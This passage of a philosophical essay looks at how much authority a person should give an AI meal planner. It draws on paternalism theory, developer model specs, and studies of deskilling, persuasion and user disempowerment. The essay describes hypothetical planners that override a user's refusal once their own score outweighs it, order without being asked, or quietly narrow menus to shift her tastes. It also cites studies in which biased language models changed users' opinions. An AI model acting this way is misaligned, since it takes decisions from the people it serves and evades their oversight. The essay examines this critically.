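| The planner chooses every dinner | 5 × 7.6 = 38 | 2 × 7.6 = 15.2 | 53.2 |
| The planner chooses on weekdays only | 5 × 7.6 = 38 | 2 × (7.0 + 1.0) = 16 | 54 |

If she only asked whether she or the planner should choose her dinners, she would hand over all seven and do worse than if she decided separately for each kind of evening. The planner's advantage is 0.6 points a dinner, so she does best by handing over only the dinners where choosing for herself is worth less than that to her.

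She can estimate what choosing is worth to her by asking how much better the planner's dinner would have to be before she would rather let it choose. If she would let it choose for her friends only when its dinner was a full point better, choosing is worth 1.0 to her on those evenings.

She has to avoid counting anything twice. If she enjoys her own dinners more because she chose them, her score of 7.0 already includes that enjoyment, and the extra 0.2 should cover only what the score leaves out. The extra can also be negative. If choosing is a burden on a Thursday and lowers the value of her own dinner by 0.3, that dinner is worth 6.7, and even a planner that scored 6.8 would be an improvement. The values may also depend on one another. After five days without choosing anything, she may care more about choosing on Saturday, or she may have lost interest.

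Now suppose a friend with a severe nut allergy is coming on Saturday. If the woman checks the ingredients unaided, the chance of a reaction is 1%. She would count a reaction as a loss of 1,000 points, so the expected loss is 10 points. If the planner screens the dishes, the chance falls to 0.1% and the expected loss to 1 point.

| What happens on Saturday | Score |
|---|---|
| She chooses unaided | 7.0 + 1.0 − 10 = −2 |
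| The planner chooses | 7.6 − 1 = 6.6 |
| She chooses among dishes that the planner has cleared | 7.0 + 1.0 − 1 = 7.0 |

The allergy gives her an overwhelming reason to use the planner, but not to let it choose the dinner. She needs its help with screening the dishes, where a mistake would be terrible and which has no demonstrative value. This assumes that she still likes what she picks from the shorter list. If screening removed her best dishes and lowered her own score by more than 0.4, letting the planner choose would be better.

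The danger is to her friend, so she can't treat the screening as a matter of personal preference. If the allergy were her own, she might be foolish to refuse the screening, but the risk would be hers to take.

### Whether appropriateness is just more competence

The sum treats choosing as one more thing that can make an evening better or worse. That suggests an argument that appropriateness was never a separate standard:

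1. A fully competent planner serves everything the woman cares about.
2. One of the things she cares about is choosing for herself, especially when she has guests.
3. A fully competent planner would therefore leave the social evenings to her.
4. A planner that takes over all seven dinners scores 53.2 when it could have scored 54, so it is simply less competent.
5. When we call a machine's decision inappropriate, we are really saying that the machine left something out.

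The planner can also count how much she dislikes having her wishes ignored, which strengthens this argument. Suppose her annoyance takes 0.5 points off the value of a dinner she didn't agree to. If she refuses the planner's dinner on a weekday, it is then worth 7.1 to her, and her own is worth 7.2. The planner therefore accepts her refusal, just as it would if it respected her right to decide.

Then the company improves the planner, and its dinners now score 7.8. A dinner she has refused is worth 7.3, which is more than 7.2, so by the same calculation the planner should order it anyway. She refuses in the same words and for the same reasons as before, but since the update her refusal no longer has any effect. Raising the penalty for annoyance to 2 points would only postpone the problem until the planner's dinners scored high enough to outweigh that too.

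Groll (2012), in *Paternalism, Respect, and the Will*, describes the difference with a medical case. Bob has had a stroke and needs a feeding tube to survive. He understands this and refuses the operation. One doctor accepts his refusal because the decision is Bob's. Another treats his refusal as part of what is good for him, weighs it against everything else, and finds it decisive. She tells him, "I have decided that you should not have surgery", because he doesn't want it. Neither doctor operates, but Bob can still object that the decision wasn't the second doctor's to make.

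In Groll's terms, the second doctor treats Bob's will as "substantially" decisive, meaning that it outweighs the other considerations. She should treat it as "structurally" decisive, meaning that it settles the matter and makes her view of his good irrelevant. Weighing a patient's wishes is right in other cases, such as Groll's example of Carl, who needs the same tube but is too confused to grasp the risks. His surrogate should ask whether forcing it on him would do more harm than good, and may decide against it because he hates the idea so much. The planner that weighs the woman's wishes against other considerations before giving back her Saturday is treating her like Carl, even though she gets the evening she wanted.

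Groll leaves open whether Bob's authority is itself justified by the good that comes of letting patients decide. Someone who cares only about results can reasonably reply that people's lives may go better overall when everyone treats an adult's refusal as final, because companies have their own interests, estimates of what people value are often wrong, and people can plan more easily if a software update can't cancel their refusal. On this view, appropriateness ultimately depends on results, but a planner's skill with dinners still doesn't give it the right to overrule the woman.

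This defence would weaken if machines' estimates became very reliable and nobody had to worry about the company's interests. But someone who thinks the woman's authority is basic would see no reason to change anything.

### Who may apply the sum

Van Oosterum (2024), in *Paternalism and Exclusion*, argues that we should go back to weighing a person's good against their claim to decide. One example is Tom, a competent adult who wants to end his life over a disappointment, such as someone else adopting the rabbit he had hoped to take home. Tom knows he will probably change his mind. Most of us think his friends are allowed to stop him. But if a competent refusal made his good irrelevant, they couldn't justify stopping him by saying it was for his own good.

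Van Oosterum therefore weighs the reason to protect someone against the reason to respect his choice, and adds that other facts can strengthen or weaken each. The reason to step in is stronger in Tom's case because the rest of his life is at stake, and the reason to leave him alone is weaker because the choice matters little even to him. When a patient refuses a blood transfusion because of his religion, his choice expresses something central to his life, so the reason to respect it is much stronger.

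The philosopher David Enoch raised the worry that whoever does this weighing is already interfering in what isn't their business. Van Oosterum replies that people who oppose paternalism also impose a view, that the reasons against interfering should usually win. But this reply overlooks that the woman can still do her own weighing and act on it if her friends disagree with her about dinner and leave her alone, whereas she can't if they overrule her.

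Tom's case shows that an absolute right to decide is hard to defend. But the case is an emergency, and the people who step in are his friends. Van Oosterum suggests that a close relationship strengthens the reason to interfere, so even on this account it matters who does the weighing. In the woman's kitchen there is no emergency, the company is not a friend, and she can be asked. The planner may do the arithmetic and show her the result, which could be useful if she has never noticed how little she cares about weekday dinners. She then decides whether to act on it, as with Raz's independence condition.

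She could find out which kind of planner she has by refusing something it predicts would be good for her and seeing what happens. Polite wording is weaker evidence. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, classifies replies such as "This is ultimately your decision to make" as preserving the user's authority to decide, but a planner could display that sentence and order the soup anyway. The study also has a category for replies that ask users what matters most to them. A planner needs to ask this because the figures of 0.2 and 1.0 in the sum have to come from her.

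### The decision that Moor would never give to a computer

Those figures are a small example of the one kind of decision Moor argued computers should never make, which is what our basic goals and values should be and what priority each should have. He meant goals such as human life and happiness, less suffering, and the search for truth. A computer should not, for instance, decide to promote the welfare of computers at the expense of human welfare.

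His reason was that we judge all other decisions by these values and have no further values to judge them by. If a computer could change them, we could no longer test whether it was serving us well. Suppose the planner could set the value of choosing to zero. The woman's own dinners would then total 49 for the week and the planner's 53.2, so the planner would appear right to take over every evening.

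Moor thought that this prohibition would hardly limit computers, because our basic goals stay fairly constant and we rarely decide to change them. The computer ethicist Deborah Johnson (2025) disagrees. In *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'*, she argues that we can't keep computers from choosing values, because of the nature of values and how they are intertwined in computer decision making.

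Suppose, for example, that the planner is choosing the woman's dinner. Her enjoyment would be 8.0 for the lasagne and 7.4 for the soup, but the lasagne has three grams more salt. If the planner subtracts 0.1 for each extra gram, the lasagne scores 7.7 and wins. If it subtracts 0.3, the lasagne scores 7.1 and the soup wins. Nobody asked the planner to decide how much her health matters compared with her pleasure, but it can't recommend either dish without doing so.

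The same is true of much simpler systems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of search engines, which influence what people see by how they order results. *Values in technology and disclosive computer ethics* explains that saying a system has built-in values does not imply that it is morally responsible for anything. So pointing out that a planner has no values of its own would not answer Johnson.

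The same problem arises in driving, where more is at stake. *Human-controllable AI* holds that society, not programmers alone, must set a self-driving car's ethical priorities, such as whether to protect its passengers or pedestrians in a crash. A society could perhaps agree on that. But the car also makes too many other decisions for people to vote on them all, such as how much to slow down near a school or how much room to give a cyclist. Each one trades a few seconds against a small risk to someone.

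If Moor's prohibition covers every decision that involves ranking one value above another, it rules out nearly everything, including the driving and medical decisions he wanted to allow. He was probably right that people rarely stop valuing health or pleasure, but they weigh one against the other at every meal, and may weigh them quite differently after a bad blood test.

A weaker prohibition survives Johnson's objection. A computer may use a priority, and even suggest one, but it should not make the final decision about it. The planner has to subtract something for salt, and it can start with a guess based on the woman's past choices, as long as she can find out what the guess is and change it.

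It may take some work to find out how much weight the planner gives salt, because a modern AI system may not contain a single number for it. She could ask the planner to compare the soup with several versions of the lasagne that differ only in how salty they are. If the lasagne loses its lead when it has two grams more salt than the soup, the planner is in effect deducting 0.3 points for each gram. If she thinks that is too much, she can tell it to give salt less weight and run the comparison again.

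## Choosing how much to hand over, and noticing when it goes wrong

Once the woman has told the planner how important salt is, she still has to decide how often it should consult her. She could use it only to look things up, let it make every decision about dinner, or choose one of several useful arrangements in between.

### Six arrangements for dinner

In this invented example, she spends 70 minutes a week choosing dinners when she does it all herself.

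| Arrangement | What the planner does | What she still decides | Minutes a week | What speaks for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information on request | Tells her how salty the stew is when she asks | Everything, including what to ask | 60 | She keeps all the practice |
| Recommendation | Suggests the soup and explains why | Whether to take the advice | 25 | She can check the reasons |
| Shortlist | Offers soup, risotto or trout | Which of the three to eat | 14 | She still chooses every night, with little effort |
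| Default | Puts soup on the menu and orders it at four o'clock unless she changes it | Whether to step in | 7 | Dinner arrives even when she forgets about it |
| Standing instruction with a veto | Plans the week within her rules, such as fish twice and at most £60 | The rules, and which dishes to strike out | 5 | She spends her effort on priorities instead of dishes |
| Full control | Chooses and orders without consulting her | Whether to continue | 0 | It suits someone who thinks of dinner as fuel |

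A shortlist saves her 56 minutes and leaves her the final choice every evening. Full control saves only 14 minutes more, so if she wants to save time, she can get most of the benefit without handing over much. Full control makes more sense if having to decide at all tires her, because she would still have to choose among the three dishes on a shortlist.

It is debatable whether a shortlist hands over more than a recommendation does. When the planner recommends soup, she can ignore it and think of something else. With a shortlist she makes the final choice, but may never think of the dishes left off it. Cosmos Institute's *Is algorithmic mediation always bad for autonomy?* describes this as a change of role, from coming up with answers to selecting from plausible ones. It argues that people still act on their own judgement but get less practice in deliberating.

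The default needs the most care, because it treats silence as agreement. That is reasonable if the woman has said, "order whatever is on the menu unless I change it". But if the company turned the default on for her, she may have been silent on Tuesday only because she was at work, and the planner is again ordering without being asked.

She doesn't have to pick one arrangement for every decision. For example, she could give the planner full control over screening dishes for nuts, but ask it only for a shortlist of the remaining dishes.

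### Agreeing to let something else decide

Sunstein, who objects to forcing people to choose, argues that choosing not to choose can be an exercise of autonomy. A diner who tells the chef to send out whatever is good has decided to let the chef choose her dinner. Likewise, when the planner orders soup on Wednesday, it uses the authority the woman gave it on Sunday.

That authority covers only what she understood she was handing over. If she agreed to let the planner "help with dinner" and it also moves her account to another supermarket, she hasn't agreed to the move. She needs to know which decisions she is handing over, whose targets the planner will use and what it may spend. She doesn't need to know how the model works.

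She also needs a real alternative. If the only shop nearby stops taking orders from anyone except planners, her agreement shows little about what she wants. The same is true if the company keeps manual ordering but makes it so slow that nobody would use it.

Finally, she has to be able to take the decision back. A cancel button helps, but leaving can still be hard if she has paid for a year in advance, or if the company keeps the recipes and notes she has saved. The harder it is to leave, the worse the planner can get before leaving is worthwhile.

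Even if a company provides all this, the woman may never look at what the planner does. Kuflik therefore adds a rule for the person who delegates. She can reasonably defer to greater expertise, human or computer, but she can't reasonably give up background oversight. From time to time she must review whether the expert is doing what she authorised it to do, and be prepared to revoke the authority if it isn't. Even when the planner has full control, she can follow this rule without reading every menu, by setting aside an evening now and then to look back over the dinners.

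### What developers tell their systems

Many AI products run on a general model from a large developer, so a planner's behaviour may depend partly on how that developer trains the model to treat users' decisions. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, aimed to maximise users' autonomy as far as was safe and feasible. On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the document around five values, including human agency, which CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* summarises as helping users make their own decisions and pursue their own goals.

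According to Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, the new version warns against two opposite mistakes. One is following instructions word for word, which fails in situations nobody foresaw. The other is secretly deciding what a user really wants, which makes a model paternalistic. A model may help someone think twice before sending an angry email, but it must not confuse its prediction with a decision the user has made, which is the mistake the unprompted planner made.

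In one of OpenAI's examples, a user has asked the model to stop him ordering sweets on impulse, and later asks for a chocolate fondant. The model should ask him one question, then place the order if he confirms that he wants an exception. His later decision therefore overrides his earlier one after a short pause. If he orders cupcakes for his child's class, the model should ask nothing, since his instruction was about impulses. Someone who struggles badly with sweets might want a longer pause, such as a rule that orders wait until morning. That would still be delegation, provided he could cancel the rule itself.

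OpenAI is stricter about limits on what a model may do for someone. Before booking a business trip to London, the model should propose a deadline and a budget, such as $4,000, and then stay within them even if going over would serve the user's interests. For the woman, £60 would be the limit even in a week when trout is a bargain at £64. The planner could tell her about the trout, but she would decide whether to spend the extra £4. The document also lets a model use priorities the user has mentioned before, such as wanting predictable hours when comparing job offers. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that the model must make such assumptions visible and let the user correct them.

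Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution*, which describes the values and behaviour the company intends for its Claude models, takes a similar position on users' decisions. It tells Claude to respect a user's right to decide things "within their own life and purview". If a user wants a software bug fixed in a way that Claude thinks is wrong, Claude may object but should still try to fix it as asked. The document accepts people's reliance on Claude if they would endorse it on reflection, as someone who asks for code might if they don't want to learn to write it. It also warns against checking in more than necessary on simple tasks, which matters because a planner that asked about every ingredient would save nobody any time.

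The documents differ more in method. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, contrasts OpenAI's principles and rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character. Anthropic explains that rules are predictable and make violations easy to identify, but fail in situations their authors didn't anticipate. A planner needs both rules and character. A £60 limit works well as a rule because the woman can check it against her receipts, but the planner can't use a rule to work out what she means by "something light, I've had a long day".

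thezvi also complains that many of OpenAI's new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance for hard cases. The fondant example becomes hard if the user confirms an exception every night for two weeks. He may have changed his mind about sweets, or he may be failing in just the way he asked the model to prevent. The model could ask him about it on a calm afternoon and do what he says.

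Both companies also refer to what people would endorse on reflection. thezvi reports that OpenAI's model should check with a user when it expects she might not endorse her own request. This is safe as long as the model accepts her answer. If it acted on its own estimate of what she would think on reflection, it would be treating her the way Groll's second doctor treated Bob, weighing his refusal instead of accepting it.

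Both companies acknowledge that their models don't always live up to the intentions stated in these documents. The company that builds the planner may also add its own instructions. Anthropic lets such companies restrict what Claude does for users, but not turn it against users' basic interests. An instruction to suggest one supermarket's fish first could fall somewhere between the two, so the woman still has to watch how her planner behaves.

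### Approving without reading

Someone with a veto can easily stop using it, and she may stop just when she needs it. Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025), in *Autonomy by Design*, trace this problem to a lack of signs that a system is failing. A damaged shovel looks and feels wrong. A radiologist can see when a patient isn't holding his breath and pause the scan. But an AI system's bad advice usually looks like its good advice, so people can only use its overall record to judge when to be suspicious.

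Candelon and colleagues (2023) found that the quality of consultants' problem-solving fell by 23% when a language model wrote the first draft of their reports. A current model would probably write a better draft. But better systems make it harder to pay attention, because there is less to catch. If the planner makes a mistake in one dinner out of 20, the woman sees one about every three weeks. If it makes a mistake in one out of 400, there is less than one a year, and she will probably have stopped reading the menu long before it happens.

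If she changes nothing for a month, she may not be reading the plans, or the planner may be very good. To find out, she can ask it to include one dish she hates, without telling her the day, and see whether she strikes it out.

Buijsman and colleagues suggest giving people a task of their own instead of asking them to correct the machine. In a breast-cancer screening study by Dembrower and colleagues (2023), a radiologist and an AI system examined the scans independently, and patients had further tests if either flagged a possible cancer. This approach saved work and detected more cancers than the usual pair of radiologists. The woman could do something similar by writing down two or three dinners she feels like before she looks at the planner's menu. If her list and the menu keep differing, she has a reason to look more closely.

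The planner could also warn her when its advice is less reliable, such as when it has no information about a guest's tastes. This would direct her attention to the dinners that need it. Buijsman and colleagues acknowledge that evidence for such warnings is still lacking.

### Losing the skill

A person who stops choosing may get worse at it, as Mill expected. Buijsman and colleagues add that she may lose confidence. Financial professionals told Wessel (2023) that as they relied more on AI, they knew less about their customers and about how to do tasks without it. Other studies found that doctors who had relied on AI systems became less confident in their ability to diagnose patients. The woman might still be able to plan a good week but no longer believe she can, and keep the planner for that reason.

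Some of the evidence that AI tools harm people's skills is weaker than it looks. In one exercise, an AI tool helped students comment on each other's work, and their comments became shorter and more generic when the researchers took the tool away. This shows that the tool helped, but to show that it had harmed their skill, we would need to compare them with students who had never used it.

Losing a skill doesn't always matter, either. *Who's in Charge?* gives the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars but have satellite navigation. By its account, losing a skill disempowers people only if they need it to see the world accurately, judge what matters to them or act on that judgment. Buijsman and colleagues similarly think it may be fine for a programmer to lose some ability to code alone if she produces better code with an assistant.

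By this standard, the woman can forget how long lentils take to cook, as long as she can still tell when her dinners have become worse. The scores from the weeks she planned herself during the ten-week trial are a good baseline. If she plans a few days herself and the scores are much lower than that baseline, she may have lost some skill, although her taste may also have changed.

### Tastes that follow the menu

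Losing a skill leaves the woman's standards intact, but if the planner changes those standards, she may feel that everything is going well. Buijsman and colleagues argue that a change in someone's values is authentically hers only if she could in principle become aware of it, because otherwise she can't judge whether it fits the person she wants to be. They consider such changes harder to repair than lost skills, since she would have to use the changed values to notice the problem.

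In an experiment, Jakesch and colleagues (2023) asked people to write about whether social media is good for society, and gave them a language model biased towards one answer to help. Both the participants' writing and the opinions they gave afterwards tended to follow the model's bias. Only 10% noticed the bias when it matched their own opinion, and 30% when it didn't.

This kind of influence can continue after people stop using the system. Buijsman and colleagues also describe an experiment by Vicente and Matute (2023) in which some people classified medical images with the help of a biased AI system. They made more errors than people who had no help, and continued to do so after the researchers took the system away.

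A conversation can also change people's minds more than a written message does. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), people reported their views on British political issues before and after a chatbot tried to change them. Talking to the chatbot was 41% more persuasive than reading an AI-written message with GPT-4o and 52% more with GPT-4.5, both of which are now old models. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

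A planner could influence the woman openly, by telling her every evening why lentils are best, or quietly, by changing what it puts on the menu. Open influence is probably easier to resist, because she knows the planner is trying to persuade her and can ask it for the case against lentils. If the planner gradually narrows the menu to her favourites, it presents no argument for her to dispute.

A change of taste isn't bad in itself, and she may come to love lentils and be glad of it. But she can only judge the change if she knows about it, so before she lets the machine choose dinner, she should write down ten dishes she loves and what she cares about in a meal.

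### Choices that are only apparent

A person can also make choices every day without ever making the larger decision herself. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, borrows three terms from the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit. People opt when they knowingly make a big, often irreversible decision their own. They drift when inertia or circumstance carries them into a future. They convert when something coerces them into new values. Ji argues that AI systems can make drifting or converting look like opting, even when people have plenty of options.

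In one of Ji's examples, a student chooses computer science because AI seems to make the degree valuable, while AI is also changing the entry-level jobs the degree was supposed to lead to. Nobody has lied to the student, and a system that ranked degrees by expected salary might have used the best available data, but a precise ranking could make the future look more certain than it is.

One dinner is a small decision, but years of dinners can add up to a big one. Suppose the planner offers the woman 20 dishes a night, all ready-made kits from its partner company. She chooses freely among them, and after two years she has become someone who doesn't cook. She might have been happy to make that choice, but nobody asked her whether she wanted to stop cooking.

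Ji's idea is hard to apply as a test, because something always shapes what people think of choosing. Parents, schools and restaurant menus all do this, and we don't usually call the resulting choices illusions. It is easier to check whether the woman can find out what the planner left out, and whether objecting would change anything. With the kits, she could ask for dishes made from scratch and see whether any appear.

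A veto can also exist formally but be hard to use. Buijsman and colleagues describe NarxCare, an American system that predicts whether patients asking for opioids may be addicted. Its screening can include painkillers bought for a pet. Doctors may depart from its advice, but the system labels those who prescribe more than it recommends as overprescribers, and they risk losing their licences. A law requiring that people be able to override a system achieves little if they get into trouble whenever they do. The woman's veto would be similarly weak if each change cost her £5 or took six screens to make.

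### How often people hand over too much

*Who's in Charge?*, a study by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, provides the best available figures. It examined 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. To protect users' privacy, AI models rated the conversations. A small model filtered out irrelevant ones, such as those that were purely technical, and a larger model rated the rest on a four-step scale from none to severe. The ratings covered conversations that could distort a user's beliefs about reality, and those in which users handed over their moral judgements or their value-laden decisions and actions.

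Severe cases of each kind appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000, and the most common kind, distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076%. When the researchers included moderate cases, the combined rate for all three kinds was about 8% in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, 5% in those about health, and below 1% in those about software development. People seem to hand over too much mainly where the decision depends on what they value.

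These figures measure the potential for harm. Signs of actual harm were rarer. About one conversation in 2,100 contained signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief, and about one in 5,600 contained signs that a user had acted against their own values. Some users sent messages that Claude had written for them and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The true rates are probably higher, because people who regret following advice don't always come back to say so.

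The differences between subjects are more trustworthy than the exact rates. The researchers found that over 95% of the larger model's ratings were within one step of human raters' on a four-step scale, but by that measure "moderate" and "severe" count as agreement. Each rating also covers a single conversation, so the study can't show whether someone's taste changes over months.

The paper also reports that, in a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for harm received a thumbs-up more often than average. A company that trains its planner mainly on customers' ratings could therefore end up encouraging them to hand over too much. The woman also can't rely on her own satisfaction as a sign that all is well.

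### The case for simply deferring

Someone might reply that if the planner really is better, the woman should follow it and stop checking. Overruling it probably makes her dinner worse, and reviewing it takes time she hoped to save. In many areas people trust the overall record over their own hunches, as insurers do when they set prices. *Who's in Charge?* agrees that deference isn't disempowering in itself, and notes that adults sometimes choose to give someone else authority over them.

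This is a good argument for following the planner on a particular evening. If it usually chooses better and she has no special information, her hunch about the trout isn't worth much. But the argument doesn't show that she should never check, because the record that justifies her trust comes from when she tested the planner. The company may have changed the model or its suppliers since then, and her life may have changed too. The record also measures success by the priorities she had then, and only she can revise those.

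How often she should check depends on what a check costs and how much it might save. Suppose the planner might start the year spending £5 a week more than it needs to, which she wouldn't notice from the taste of the food. If she never checks, she would lose £260 over the year. Checking every 13 weeks would limit the loss to £65. If each check takes half an hour and she values that time at £10, four checks cost £40 and would save her £195 if the problem arose, so they are worth it if the chance of the problem is more than about one in five. Checking every month instead would cost another £80 and save at most another £43 or so.

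So the person who wants to defer is right that constant checking can be a waste. For something as minor as socks, the woman might reasonably never check. But for anything that matters more, Kuflik's rule takes little effort to follow. She can check once a quarter and after any major update, and defer the rest of the time.

### Checks after a month

The first month is worth checking more closely because she is still finding out what she has agreed to. These checks should take an evening or two, plus three days of planning her own dinners.

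1. **Reading:** Did she catch the dish she hates? If not, she should either start reading the menu or admit that the planner has full control and decide whether she wants that.
2. **Skill:** She plans three dinners without help and compares her scores with those from the trial. Three dinners can reveal only a large drop, but a large drop is what she needs to know about.
3. **Taste:** She rereads her list of ten favourite dishes and what she cared about. If something has changed, can she say why, and is she glad?
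4. **Options:** She asks the planner for five dishes it considered and left out, and for its reasons. If the reasons serve the company better than they serve her, she should change its instructions.
5. **Limits:** She adds up the receipts and looks for anything the planner did that she hadn't authorised.
6. **Taking it back:** She pauses the planner for a few days and notes how long it took, what it cost and whether the planner stayed off.

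If one of these goes badly, she could go back to choosing from the planner's shortlist instead of giving it full control, or take back only the social evenings, without cancelling the whole arrangement. But if she can't pause the planner, she should stop using it, however good the dinners are.
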